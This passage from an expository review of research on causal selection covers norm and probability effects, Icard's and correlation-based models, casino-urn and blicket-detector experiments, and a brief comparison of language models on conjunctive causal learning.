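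Icard and colleagues designed the measure to fit three effects they already knew about, so those effects are weak evidence for it, though none of the earlier measures they surveyed fitted more than two of them. Deflation is better evidence. The formula implied that a rule-breaker might seem less of a cause, so they looked for that effect, which nobody had considered before as far as they knew. They did not test whether people imagine alternatives one at a time, and they say the formula could hold even if people don't.

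The measure does less well at comparing the two structures. If neither person breaks a rule, P(C) and P(A) should be about equal, so call both p. The conjunctive strength then exceeds the disjunctive one by (1 − p)², which is never negative, so a person should seem at least as much of a cause when both people are needed. But when nobody broke a rule, Billy's ratings were lower when both were needed (3.37) than when either was enough (4.18), and so were Suzy's (4.11 and 4.62). People may use a seven-point scale differently for different stories, but the formula still predicts how a rule changes ratings within one structure better than it predicts the ratings themselves.

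### When both people break a rule

The conjunctive formula has another consequence, which its inventors noticed only later. Two people, Sam and Brook, each do something, and the outcome needs both. Let P be 0.9 for an act that follows the rules and 0.1 for one that breaks them. Sam's strength as a cause is then:

| | Brook follows the rules | Brook breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sam follows the rules | 0.91 | 0.19 |
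| Sam breaks a rule | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Breaking a rule raises Sam's causal strength by 0.08 if Brook behaves and by 0.72 if Brook doesn't. Brook's misconduct lowers Sam's causal strength by 0.72 if Sam behaves, but by only 0.08 if Sam is breaking a rule too. The second drop is smaller because Brook's conduct matters only when we check whether Sam's act was sufficient, and we seldom check this for an act that Sam should not have done.

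Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, announced this prediction publicly before collecting their data. They gave 1,000 people one of five stories. In one, a library has two copies of a new book. Sam and Brook each check one out, or else one or both of them, barred from borrowing because of late fees, slip a copy into a bag. A third reader then finds none left. In a second experiment, with 3,000 people, the culprits were parts of a machine or organs of an alien. The machine buzzes if a red and a black wire touch the battery together, and each wire may or may not be supposed to touch it. The effects, in points on the seven-point scale, were:

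| | Stories about people | Stories about parts and organs |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from one's own violation, other behaves | 2.30 | 0.98 |
| Rise from one's own violation, other violates too | 2.75 | 1.55 |
| Fall from the other's violation, oneself behaving | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| Fall from the other's violation, oneself violating too | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Both predicted differences appeared in both experiments, though each was only about half a point. Without the values of P, we can't use the formula to calculate how large they should be. Gill and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing data from a game with known odds and did not find it, so it may not extend to events that are merely unlikely.

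The experiments rule out the explanation that Suzy's rating falls because a fixed amount of causation is divided among the causes. On that view, whatever Sam gains by breaking a rule, Brook must lose. Sam gains more when Brook is also breaking a rule, so Brook should lose more too. In fact, a person's rating falls less when that person is also breaking a rule. This agrees with the forest fire that needed both the lightning and the match, where each could account for all of the damage.

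### Children and a music box

If adults reason this way, the next question is when they start. Ozdemir and Walker (2025), in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?*, used a task without people or rules. They showed adults and children aged five to seven three stars. One star spun every time, one spun half the time and one never did. Spinning stars powered a music box. A big box played only if both of the stars on it spun, and a small box played if at least one did. In the test, the reliable star and the half-reliable star both spun, and the box played. Participants were asked whether it played because one star spun or because the other did.

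Other participants saw two stars that failed to spin and a box that stayed silent. The big box is silent if either star fails to spin, so its silence has a disjunctive structure, while the small box's silence has a conjunctive structure because both stars must fail. Whether a box is conjunctive or disjunctive therefore depends on whether we are explaining the music or the silence.

The 51 adults' choices depended on the structure. When both events were needed, 78 percent chose the abnormal one, and when either was enough, 79 percent chose the normal one. Of the 32 children, 31 chose the normal one regardless of the structure. Children might have preferred a star that always behaved the same way, so the second experiment paired a star that spun three times in four with one that spun once in four. This made no difference to the children, 30 of whom chose the normal event. The adults' preference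 for the abnormal event when both were needed fell to 67 percent, which is not clearly different from chance with so few people.

In the third experiment, fans pushed balls that knocked another ball toward a goal, so participants could see how the causes worked. The 73 adults answered much as before. The 32 new children still chose the normal event 94 percent of the time when either event was enough. But when both were needed, 43 percent chose the abnormal event, compared with almost none in the earlier experiment with the stars.

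Ozdemir and Walker conclude that children can combine normality with causal structure, perhaps because seeing the mechanism helps them imagine what would have happened otherwise. That is plausible, but 43 percent is about what guessing would produce. The children no longer preferred the normal event, but they didn't prefer the abnormal one as adults did. In the first two experiments, they may have used a simpler strategy, matching the star that usually works with a box that works.

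When asked which of the two was the reason, 60 of the 108 children across the three experiments first answered "both", and the experimenter had to press them to pick one.

### Blame

Perhaps people want to blame whoever misbehaved, and they say "he caused it" to justify the blame. The psychologist Mark Alicke and his colleagues have defended a view like this. It easily explains the pen case, and it could also explain Suzy's lower rating, since someone who holds Billy responsible may want to excuse her.

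Two results count against it as a full explanation. First, supersession still occurs when the outcome gives no reason to blame anyone. In the second experiment of Kominsky and colleagues, Billy and Suzy use a central computer at the same moment, which accidentally deletes some emails. When the emails contained dangerous viruses, people thought the result very good, but Suzy's rating still fell from 4.27 to 2.90 if company rules barred Billy from the computer at that hour.

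Second, a wish to blame Billy should raise his rating even when one person is enough to set off the detector, because he is still the one who should not be there. Instead, his rating is lower than when he is supposed to be there, an effect called deflation. A defender could say that he deserves less blame because the alarm would have sounded without him. That may explain why the rule-breaker's rating is lower than when both people were needed, but it does not explain deflation, because Billy's arrival is just as redundant when he is supposed to be there.

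Blame may still add something when people are involved. Icard and colleagues found that breaking a rule raised Billy's rating less in the one story with a good outcome, and they suggest that people are reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with it. In Gill and colleagues' stories about people, a person's own violation moved the rating three to five times as much as the other person's did. In their stories about wires and organs, the two effects were almost equal, as they are in the formula with the values 0.9 and 0.1. One reading is that imagining alternatives produces effects of similar size in both kinds of story, and that blame further increases the wrongdoer's own rating. But the questions in the two experiments were also worded differently, so the results don't establish that blame has this effect.

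Earlier evidence from children also suggests that blame plays a role. According to Ozdemir and Walker, when bears are allowed to take pens and hedgehogs aren't, five-year-olds tend to say that the hedgehog caused the shortage. They say so even if the hedgehog didn't know the rule, whereas adults take its ignorance into account.

### What the question asks

Another doubt is about how people interpret the question. Everyone can see that the professor and the assistant both took a pen, so someone asked whether the professor "caused the problem" may reasonably suppose that the psychologist wants to know who is accountable. On this view, rules don't affect people's causal thinking, and people are answering the question they think the psychologist means to ask.

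Others attribute the effect to the meaning of the word "cause". In *Two types of typicality*, Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) discuss a computer that crashes when two people log in at once. Lauren uses the authorized terminal and Jane an unauthorized one, neither knowing about the other, and people are more likely to say that Jane caused the crash. These philosophers have argued that in ordinary English, saying that someone caused an outcome largely expresses that the person is responsible for it.

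Schwenkler and Sievers point out in *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm* that "cause" is not among the hundred most common English verbs. We mostly talk about causation with words like "break", "push", "make" and "take". They rewrote the story of the pens to say only that the professor and the assistant went to look for one, then asked people to rate two statements. People agreed more that Professor Smith "caused the problem" if he was not allowed to use the pens (5.32) than if he was (3.70), but they agreed about equally that he "took a pen" (5.82 and 5.97). In later experiments with other verbs, rules often made no difference to the ratings, but they did when the verb itself had negative connotations.

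The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, as Schwenkler and Sievers partly concede. The pens ran out only because two people took them, but Professor Smith could take a pen without anyone else's contribution. If rules influence us by changing which alternatives we imagine for the other contributors, they shouldn't affect whether we say that Professor Smith "took a pen".

Deflation is again a problem for these explanations, since it would be odd to treat Billy as less accountable for the alarm because he broke a rule. The pattern also does not depend on the verb "cause". People judged whether Alex won "because of" the coin flip and whether the buzzing occurred "because" the red wire touched the battery, and nobody holds a coin or a wire responsible.

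### Colliding balls

Gerstenberg and Icard (2020), in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, tried to remove the social element by showing people animations. As Woodward (2025) describes the set-up in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, balls A and B roll toward a third ball, E, which may then pass through a gate. Each has to get past a blocker, and one blocker lets its ball through much more often than the other. In some animations E needs a push from both balls, and in others one push is enough. People then chose whether it was better to say that E went through the gate because A got past its blocker or because B did.

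When E needed both balls, people overwhelmingly chose the one that usually got blocked, but when either was enough, they chose the one that usually got through. This is the same reversal as in the stories with people, even though the animations contained nobody to blame.

This is a strong reply to the claim that the whole pattern comes from blame or accountability. It is weaker against the claim about conversation, because people still had to choose between two true statements and may have looked for the more informative one. It also concerns only what usually happens. People's responses to unlikely collisions make it likely, but do not prove, that they respond to broken rules for the same reason.

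The animations also revealed a case that the measure gets wrong. If E needs both A and B to enter the gate and both are blocked, its failure has a disjunctive structure, because blocking either ball would have been enough. The formula gives a higher score to the ball that usually gets blocked, but people split evenly between the two. By contrast, Ozdemir and Walker's adults did not choose significantly differently when explaining silence instead of music, so it is unclear how people treat outcomes that fail to occur.

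### Selection as one kind of causal judgment

Lewis called picking out one cause among many "invidious discrimination" and refused to discuss how people do it. Woodward thinks he was wrong to treat the practice as unprincipled. If dry leaves are common and lit matches rare, and we want to start a fire, we should supply a match. If two diseases are each fatal and we want to prevent deaths, we should attack the more common one. Selecting the abnormal cause in a conjunctive structure and the normal one in a disjunctive structure could therefore be a way to identify the best place to intervene. Woodward also considers the idea that people treat the disjunctive question like a diagnosis. A doctor who doesn't know which of two diseases produced a symptom should suspect the more frequent one, and people may carry this habit over to cases where they know both causes occurred.

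But Woodward agrees with Lewis that some causal judgments have nothing to do with selection. We have to identify the relevant causes before we can select among them. In the case of the two stones thrown at a bottle, Suzy's stone broke it and Billy's did not, regardless of how often they throw stones or what the rules about throwing are. Woodward cites forthcoming experiments with simulated collisions, in which the first object gets ratings near the top of the scale and the late one near zero, regardless of how often each kind of event occurs. Similarly, whether a poison killed a particular man doesn't depend on how often people swallow it. In Woodward's view, the two kinds of judgment address different questions about the same structure, so it is a mistake to infer from the pens that rules influence every causal claim.

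Some psychologists disagree and think a single process decides both whether something is a cause and how much of one it is. Woodward expects that people who select one cause would still agree that the other was a cause, but knows of no published experiment that asks them. The motion detector ratings do not support this expectation. When Billy broke the rule and the detector needed two people, Suzy's average rating was 2.46 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. On the whole, people disagreed that she had caused the detector to go off, although it would not have gone off without her. They may have taken the statement as a claim that she was *the* cause. Some children first answered "both", which suggests that it is easy to judge both to be causes when the question does not discourage it.

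McDonald asks what would follow for causation itself even if our concept of a cause did involve rules. Some philosophers conclude that whether one event caused another partly depends on norms. McDonald resists this conclusion by treating causation as always relative to a range of possibilities. The assistant's taking a pen is a cause of the shortage relative to possibilities in which the professor also takes one, but not relative to those in which he obeys the rule, since a pen would then have been left anyway. Both facts hold independently of us, and the rules only direct our attention to the possibilities in which everyone obeys them.

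McDonald does not work through the motion detector, but the same steps apply. If one person is enough to set off the detector and Billy should have stayed away, we imagine him absent. Suzy's arrival then makes all the difference, while Billy's makes none because she is there anyway, which explains why his rating falls. But if both were supposed to come in, we hold both arrivals fixed, and neither makes a difference. Suzy's rating should therefore rise when Billy breaks the rule, but Kominsky and colleagues found that it did not change. McDonald could still be right that the causal facts are independent of us, but people must choose among the possibilities in some subtler way than by imagining that everyone obeyed the rules.

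## A casino game with known odds

People who read the stories about pens and motion detectors learn that an event is usual, rare or forbidden, but not how rare it is. Icard and colleagues' formulas use numerical probabilities, so a stricter test requires cases in which people can see the odds. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) used a casino game. Joe takes a ball from each of two boxes without looking. In one version, he wins a dollar only if the left box gives him a green ball and the right box a blue one. In the other, either ball is enough. Joe draws both winning balls and gets the dollar.

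Participants saw a picture of the two boxes. The share of green balls in the left box and the share of blue balls in the right box each varied from 10 to 100 percent in steps of ten, giving 100 combinations. Participants then rated, from 1 (totally disagree) to 9 (totally agree), the statement that drawing the green ball caused Joe to win. The conjunctive version had 999 participants and the disjunctive version had 1,013. Nearly all rated five combinations, so each combination received about 50 ratings in each version. Morris and colleagues converted the average ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

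### Rare draws and certain draws

When Joe needed both balls, people saw the green draw as more of a cause if green balls were rarer, and as less of a cause if blue balls were rarer. These are the inflation and supersession effects already known from the stories.

When either ball was enough to win, people gave the green ball a lower causal rating the rarer it was, an effect called deflation. Unexpectedly, they also gave it a lower rating the more likely the blue ball was. Icard's formula for the disjunctive case is just P(C), here the chance of green, so the odds of blue should make no difference, and earlier experiments with stories had found none. The new effect is small and comes mostly from games in which every ball in the right box was blue, though a tiny effect remains without those games. Morris and colleagues call it reverse supersession and advise caution about it.

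Certainty also had a disproportionate effect in other ways. The table compares the average ratings for draws that were certain to succeed with the range a straight-line trend through the other odds would predict.

| | Range predicted by the trend | Average rating of the green draw |
|---|---|---|
| Joe needs both, green is certain | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Joe needs both, blue is certain | 0.53 to 0.55 | 0.70 |
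| Either is enough, blue is certain | 0.67 to 0.70 | 0.64 |

In both versions, when blue was certain, people rated a rare green ball and a common one about the same, except that in the conjunctive game the rating dropped sharply when green was also certain. When green was certain, the odds of blue had no detectable effect in either version.

Let c be the chance of drawing green and a the chance of drawing blue. Icard's conjunctive formula is 1 − c(1 − a). If blue is certain, this equals 1 whatever the odds of green. That agrees with the ratings for every c below 1. But if green is certain, the formula equals a, so blue should matter most when it is certain too, which is where people ignored it. Over all 100 combinations, Icard's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.73 in the conjunctive game and 0.64 in the disjunctive one. No other measure that Morris and colleagues tested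 did better in either game.

### Imagined replays

In *When do we think that X caused Y?*, Quillien (2020) guesses that causal judgments help people find causes that would bring about the outcome in many different circumstances. Oxygen is a poor candidate for the cause of a fire because most places with oxygen are not burning. On this view, we judge the green ball by imagining many replays of the game and considering how closely drawing green goes with winning. If nothing influences both the draw and the win, the measure of this association is their ordinary correlation, which is 1 when two events always occur together and 0 when there is no association.

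Suppose that the replays follow the odds in the boxes and nothing else. The correlation takes three steps:

1. Find how much drawing green changes the chance of winning. If Joe needs both balls, it raises the chance from 0 to a, a change of a. If either is enough, it raises the chance from a to 1, a change of 1 − a.
2. Find how much the draw and the win each vary across replays. An event with chance p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The chance of drawing green is c. The chance of winning is ca if Joe needs both balls and c + a − ca if either is enough.
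3. Multiply the change from step 1 by the standard deviation of the draw, and divide by that of the win.

If Joe needs both balls, this gives

a × √[c(1 − c) / (ca(1 − ca))] = √[a(1 − c) / (1 − ca)].

If either ball is enough, he loses with chance (1 − c)(1 − a), so the result is

(1 − a) × √[c(1 − c) / ((c + a − ca)(1 − c)(1 − a))] = √[c(1 − a) / (c + a − ca)].

The odds of blue now appear in both formulas. In the disjunctive game, suppose that 20 percent of the balls in the left box are green and 20 percent of those in the right box are blue. In 100 replays, Joe draws green 20 times and wins every time. In the other 80 he wins only if he draws blue, which happens 16 times. Green raises his chance of winning from 20 to 100 percent, and its strength is √(0.16/0.36) = 0.67. If 80 percent of the balls in the right box are blue, he wins 64 of the 80 games without green. Green then raises his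 chance only from 80 to 100 percent, and its strength falls to √(0.04/0.84) = 0.22. The correlation model predicts the unexpected result, while Icard's measure gives 0.2 in both cases.

| Chance of green | Chance of blue | Needs both: correlation | Needs both: Icard | Either enough: correlation | Either enough: Icard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
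| 80% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

The two correlation columns contain the same numbers in reverse order. Joe loses the disjunctive game only if he misses both green and blue, so losing has a conjunctive structure. Replacing two events with their opposites doesn't change their correlation.

The conjunctive formula also fits people's ratings near certainty. With half of the right box blue, it gives the green draw a strength of 0.41 when c is 0.8, 0.30 when c is 0.9 and 0 when c is 1, so the last drop is by far the largest. The strength is 1 if blue is certain and c is below 1, and 0 if green is certain and a is below 1. The disjunctive formula fits less well. If blue is certain, it gives green a strength of 0, because Joe would have won every replay anyway, but people's average rating was 0.64.

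In the conjunctive game, the correlation model fitted people's ratings better than Icard's measure, at 0.87 against 0.73. In the disjunctive game it predicts reverse supersession, but it fitted worse, at 0.47 against 0.64. It probably exaggerates the effect, since people's ratings moved by a few hundredths while the formula's output can fall by two thirds. Quillien also tried a version that expresses the strength of the green draw relative to that of the blue one, and this matched Icard's 0.64. But if we adjust Icard's measure in the same way, it also implies that a likelier blue ball makes green look weaker, because blue's strength has risen. So reverse supersession counts against Icard's original formula, but it does not show that people track correlations.

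### Staying close to what happened

Replays that follow the odds alone leave out the fact that Joe drew a green ball, although we are supposed to be imagining how his own game could have gone differently. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, therefore borrowed an idea from research on how people answer "what if" questions. In each replay, each draw repeats what actually happened with probability s, and otherwise follows the odds.

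The two formulas stay the same, except that s + (1 − s)c replaces c and s + (1 − s)a replaces a. The value of s that best fitted the new experiments was 0.73, which turns a 20 percent chance into 78 percent and an 80 percent chance into 95 percent. In the worked example, the strength of green now falls from 0.42 to 0.21 as blue becomes more common, so the prediction still holds.

Existing data could not show whether replays stay close to the facts, so Quillien and Lucas designed a game to test this. A player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are colored. Each urn holds 20 balls, with 1 colored ball in one urn, 10 in another and 19 in the third. Participants played ten rounds to learn the odds and then watched someone else play.

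In the first study this player drew three colored balls, one more than needed to win. The rare ball almost never comes up and the common one almost always does, so the result depends on the middle urn in about nine games in ten. The middle draw has a correlation of 0.90 with winning, and each of the others has a correlation of 0.22. People also rated the middle draw highest, at 6.52 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.52 for the rare draw and 5.12 for the common one. Icard's measure instead ranks the common draw highest.

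In the second study the player missed the common ball and won with the other two. People now rated the rare draw 7.65 and the middle one 6.36, reversing their order from the first study. The urns and practice rounds were the same in both studies, so participants must have responded to what happened in the round they watched. Replays based on the odds alone cannot produce the reversal, but those with s at 0.73 do. Their predictions correlate at 0.99 with the five average ratings from the two studies, against 0.67 for Icard's measure. The reversal is better evidence than this correlation, because Quillien and Lucas predicted it in advance, while the correlation rests on only five numbers and they chose s partly to fit them.

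The correlation model can't handle preemption on its own. Quillien points out that it gives Billy's late stone some strength as a cause of the broken bottle, because his throw would have made a difference in some replays. Like Woodward, he and Lucas distinguish selecting among causes from identifying them, so a definition like Halpern and Pearl's would first have to rule out Billy's throw as a cause.

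### Rating two draws as one cause

Participants in these experiments judged one event at a time. But under Halpern's 2015 definition, the lightning and the match cause the disjunctive fire only as a pair. When people say "A and B caused it", they may mean that A and B together form a single cause, or they may just be combining their separate judgments of A and B.

Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural causes*, tested this with the same three urns. John draws three colored balls and wins. The 356 participants included in the analysis rated statements such as "John won because he drew colored balls from boxes A and B" for each draw, each pair of draws and all three together.

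People rated "middle and common" clearly higher than "rare and middle", even though the rare draw and the common draw received similar ratings on their own. If people rated a pair by adding or averaging the ratings of its draws, the two pairs would have received similar ratings. The correlation model gives the same order as people do if we treat a pair as one event that occurs when both draws succeed. By the odds alone, the correlation with winning is 0.95 for "middle and common", because most wins happen that way, and only 0.16 for "rare and middle".

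The evidence for the model is weaker than the evidence against adding. People rated "rare and middle" above "rare and common", though the model predicts the reverse. On a standard score that weighs fit against complexity, the model beat simple averaging on the pairs by less than one point, while an extended version of Icard's measure won by about eighteen points.

The second experiment used a richer rule. Urns A and B contain purple balls and urns C and D yellow ones, and John wins with two purple balls or two yellow ones:

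win = (A and B) or (C and D).

Urns A, B, C and D each hold 20 balls, of which 14, 2, 4 and 19 are colored. The final sample was 311 people, who each made 36 ratings over four rounds. In one round John drew a colored ball from all four urns. People rated pairs of the same color 7.02 on average and mixed pairs 4.90. Among single draws they favored the two rare ones, B and C, so adding the single ratings would make "B and C" the best pair. But people rated it far below "A and B" and "C and D". The correlation model was also wrong here, because it ranked the mixed pair "A and C" above "A and B".

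Konuk and colleagues do not discuss what this result means for Halpern's definition. If we take away both purple balls, John still wins with the yellow ones, so "A and B" is not a cause under the 2015 version. If we take away one ball of each color, he loses. The causes under that version are therefore the four mixed pairs, which people liked least. The same-color pairs they preferred are minimal sufficient sets, as in Mackie's account. When people accept a pair as one cause, they seem to have in mind a complete way of winning, not the smallest change that would have prevented the win. The first experiment could not show this, because any two of the three draws were enough to win, and removing any two was also the smallest change that would have prevented the win.

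A defender of Halpern's definition can reply that it concerns what the causes are, not how good an explanation sounds. Konuk and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred matching pairs because they represent the two ways of winning as separate routes, but they admit that a simple liking for matching colors could also have contributed.

In the disjunctive forest fire, either the lightning or the match is enough on its own, so the two together are not a minimal sufficient set. Konuk and colleagues did not test a plain disjunctive case with two events. If we apply their extended correlation model to Joe's disjunctive game, the pair is always weaker than either draw alone. With even odds for both boxes, each draw has a strength of 0.58 and the pair 0.33. When Joe needs both balls, the pair has a strength of 1, because drawing both is the same as winning. By contrast, Halpern's 2015 version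 counts the pair as the cause in the disjunctive game and each draw as a separate cause in the conjunctive one.

People did not always prefer longer lists of causes. In another round, John missed the yellow ball from C, so his yellow ball from D was useless. Of the 311 participants, 260 gave "A and B" the highest possible rating. Adding D to the list lowered the ratings.

### Explaining a loss

The models did badly on the rounds John lost. When he draws four white balls, one white ball from each color would have been enough to lose, so the likelier white balls, from B and C, should look like the stronger causes, as in other disjunctive cases. But people preferred the rarer ones, from A and D. The predictions of the correlation model and of Icard's measure correlated negatively with people's judgments (−0.38 and −0.42).

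Konuk and colleagues suggest an explanation based on language. "The boys didn't do their homework" usually means that none of them did, not just that at least one didn't. Perhaps people likewise judge causes of losing as if it required *all* the balls to be white, even though they know that fewer would be enough. That would make losing a conjunctive outcome, for which rare events seem more important. When the models used this stricter condition in 77 percent of replays, the correlations rose to 0.82 and 0.87. The idea is tentative, because Konuk and colleagues estimated the 77 percent from the same ratings they wanted to explain. But it fits a puzzling earlier result from Gerstenberg and Icard's animations, in which people split evenly over why a ball failed to go through a gate when it had needed a push from two others.

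### From averages to individuals

People can disagree widely even when their average rating is moderate. In Joe's conjunctive game, about 70 percent of the average ratings lay between 4 and 6 on the nine-point scale, but only 20 percent of the individual ratings did. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 56 judgments from each of 47 students to fit the models to each student separately (*Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*).

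The students learned that in mice, hormone A usually produces hormone B, and hormones B and C each usually produce D. "Usually" matters because causes in daily life are rarely as reliable as the rules of a casino game. For particular mice, the students judged how likely one hormone would have been if another had been different, and to what extent D was present or absent because of each of the other hormones.

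One of the two best models used replays like those of Quillien and Lucas. The other, a new one, starts from what actually happened and lets the imagined situation drift away from it in a limited number of steps. The two models fitted about equally well, and their predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the judgments averaged over all students. For individual students, the correlation fell to 0.73 for judgments about causes and 0.64 for judgments about what would have happened. A model that ignores what actually happened best fitted about a fifth of the students.

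The value of s also varies greatly. It was 0.73 in Quillien and Lucas's studies, 0.89 in the first experiment on pairs and 0.21 in the second, and the median for Rehder and colleagues' students was 0.26. The models differ in some details, so we shouldn't expect exact agreement. But if s describes a general habit of imagination, it is hard to see why it would change so much from one game of urns to another.

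Some errors remain even in the averages. For a mouse with all four hormones, both models underestimated how strongly students attributed D's presence to the other hormones, especially A, which affects D only through B. For a mouse with only B, the models overestimated how strongly students attributed D's absence to the absence of C.

The models are also wrong about what people hold fixed. Suppose a mouse has C and D but not B, and we ask whether it would still have D without C. In some of the models' replays, B appears and produces D. The students judged D less likely than the models predicted, apparently because they assumed that B would still be absent. Rehder and colleagues suggest that the students kept B as it was because it does not depend on C. Quillien and Lucas use one value of s for every variable, so their replays change B as readily as they change variables that do depend on C.

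## Finding out which structure is at work

So far we have assumed that we know the rule. To study how people infer it from evidence, psychologists use a toy called a blicket detector, which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. The detector is a box that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Blickets look like any other blocks, so people can identify them only by seeing what the box does. In some versions one blicket is enough to light the box, and in others it takes a combination.

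### Which tests separate the rules

Suppose there are two blocks, A and B, and the box always works the same way. There are five possibilities:

| | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | lit | dark | lit |
| Only B matters | dark | lit | lit |
| Either is enough | lit | lit | lit |
| Both are needed | dark | dark | lit |
| Neither matters | dark | dark | dark |

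The last column is the same in the first four rows, so if the box lights with both blocks on it, we can rule out only the last possibility. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* that one success with both blocks is compatible with A lighting the box alone, B lighting it alone, and the two lighting it together.

If we already know that both blocks matter, we only need to place A on the box alone. If the box lights, either block is enough, and if it stays dark, both are needed. Otherwise we have to try each block alone, and if neither lights the box, we also need to try them together to tell whether both are needed or neither matters.

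With more blocks, the best test depends on the rule. Jiang and Lucas (2024), in *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships*, imagine a child who uses a small light to find the good batteries in a drawer. If one good battery is enough, trying them one at a time works well. If the light needs two, a single battery always leaves it dark, whether good or bad.

The matching strategy for the conjunctive rule is to put every block on the box and take them off one at a time, returning each before removing the next. If the box needs all the blickets, it goes dark exactly when we remove a blicket. This is the but-for test, so it fails under the disjunctive rule if there are two or more blickets. So neither rule is harder to discover for someone who uses both strategies. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, found that a program that always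 chose the most informative action needed about the same number of actions for either rule. The conjunctive rule is harder for someone who only tries blocks one at a time.

### Four-year-olds and undergraduates

People rarely start from nothing. Someone who has used one microwave expects the next one to need both a plug in the socket and a press of a button. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014), in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, tested whether people carry a rule from one set of blocks to another. Their first experiment, with 32 four-year-olds and 143 undergraduates, went like this:

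1. One group saw evidence that a single blicket lights the box. The other saw three blocks fail alone and a particular pair succeed.
2. Everyone then saw the same trials with new blocks, D, E and F. D failed alone three times, E failed alone once, and D and F together lit the box twice.
3. The experimenter asked whether each new block was a blicket.

Nobody saw F on the box alone, so the new trials fit both rules. If one blicket is enough to light the box, D can't be a blicket, and F must have lit it. If it takes two, D and F are both blickets. The answers about D therefore show which rule people had in mind.

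A second experiment tested 74 children, mostly aged four and five, and 82 undergraduates on slightly different trials. The table gives the share of answers that called D a blicket.

| | Saw that one is enough | Saw that two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Children, first experiment | 19% | 66% |
| Undergraduates, first experiment | 6% | 23% |
| Children, second experiment | 32% | 92% |
| Undergraduates, second experiment | 11% | 25% |

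The children accepted the conjunctive rule when the evidence supported it, but most of the adults did not. Only 42 percent of the children who saw no earlier evidence called D a blicket, so the children didn't simply favor combinations.

The second experiment also asked people which blocks they would use to turn the machine on, to check whether adults were just stricter about the word "blicket". Of the 25 children who had seen that two were needed, 21 chose more than one block, while 18 of the 28 adults chose a single block. This suggests that the adults weren't just being strict about the word, because they had watched D and F light the box together and had never seen F light it alone, and using both would have worked under either rule. In a third experiment, 27 students judged which flowers make a toy bear sneeze, and none of them included the flower that played the part of D.

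### Prior expectations

Lucas and colleagues attribute the difference to what people expected beforehand. In Bayesian reasoning, we multiply how plausible a hypothesis was at the start by how well it predicts the evidence. Someone who is nearly certain that one blicket is enough can blame a block's failure on bad luck.

Suppose two blickets each fail to light the box alone and then light it together. If the box needs two blickets and always lights when it has them, this result is certain. If one blicket is enough but each works only half the time, the chance is 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4, or about 0.19. The result is therefore a little over 5 times as likely under the conjunctive rule. A person who began 60 percent sure that one blicket is enough should now be 78 percent sure that two are needed, but a person who began 95 percent sure should still be 78 percent sure that one is enough.

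When Lucas and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the answers, the adults' answers matched a firm expectation that one blicket is enough, while the children's matched a much wider range of expectations. But the data could not rule out that children have expectations similar to adults' and are more willing to try out unlikely ideas. Children are not better learners in every sense, because if most causes in daily life work separately, as Lucas and colleagues think plausible, the adults' expectation will usually be right.

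The pattern also appears outside American universities and their preschools. *Causal Learning Across Culture and Socioeconomic Status* (2019) reports a study of 435 people in which low-income children and adults in Peru generally performed like middle-class Americans, while low-income American children showed some differences.

### Choosing one's own tests

In all these studies an experimenter decided what people saw. Samiei and colleagues gave 306 adults a similar box with four objects. A third of them chose their own tests. Another third each watched the tests and results of one of the first group. The rest proposed tests of their own but saw the results of somebody else's. Half of each group had a box that needed all of its special objects together, and they did as follows:

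| | Right rule | Exactly the right objects |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their own tests | 82% | 69% |
| Watched someone else's tests | 69% | 45% |
| Proposed tests, saw other results | 57% | 12% |

The watchers had the same evidence as the people they watched, so a difference in evidence cannot explain why the watchers did worse. With 51 people in each row, the gap between 82 and 69 percent could be due to chance, but the gap in finding the objects is harder to explain that way. People who chose their own tests still ran more of them under the conjunctive rule, averaging 9.6 when all the objects were needed and 6.4 when any one was enough.

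This weakens the idea that adults are simply poor at conjunctive rules. It doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Samiei and colleagues asked people about the box they had just explored and gave them the two rules to choose from, whereas the undergraduates had to apply a rule to new blocks without being told what it was. Children who explore for themselves seem to put in about the same effort under either rule. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), they averaged 12.45 actions with the conjunctive box and 12.39 with the disjunctive one.

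GX-Chen and colleagues gave a text version of the task to language models, which did well with the disjunctive rule and badly with the conjunctive one, more like adults than like four-year-olds. Some newer models do better. In Samiei and colleagues' study, GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 conjunctive trials and all 24 disjunctive ones. The other five models did much worse with the conjunctive rule. DeepSeek's reasoning model, for example, solved all 24 disjunctive trials but only 8 conjunctive ones. The agents in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) solved the basic conjunctive and disjunctive tasks in every run.

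### Learning the rule from an explanation

We can sometimes learn the rule from what somebody says, without any tests. Suppose storms are common in the forest and arson is rare. A ranger who knows how fires spread there says, "It burned because of the match." People tend to cite the unusual event when both events were needed and the usual one when either was enough, so her choice suggests that the fire needed both. If she had blamed the lightning, we would suspect that either was enough.

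Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference From Explanation*, tested whether people reason this way. They recruited 213 people and analyzed the answers of the 143 who passed their checks. Some saw the colliding balls described earlier, and others saw Billy and Suzy's motion detector. The experiment had two stages:

1. People watched both events occur under each rule and chose which of the two to cite. They cited the unusual one 87 percent of the time when both were needed, and 33 percent of the time when either was enough.
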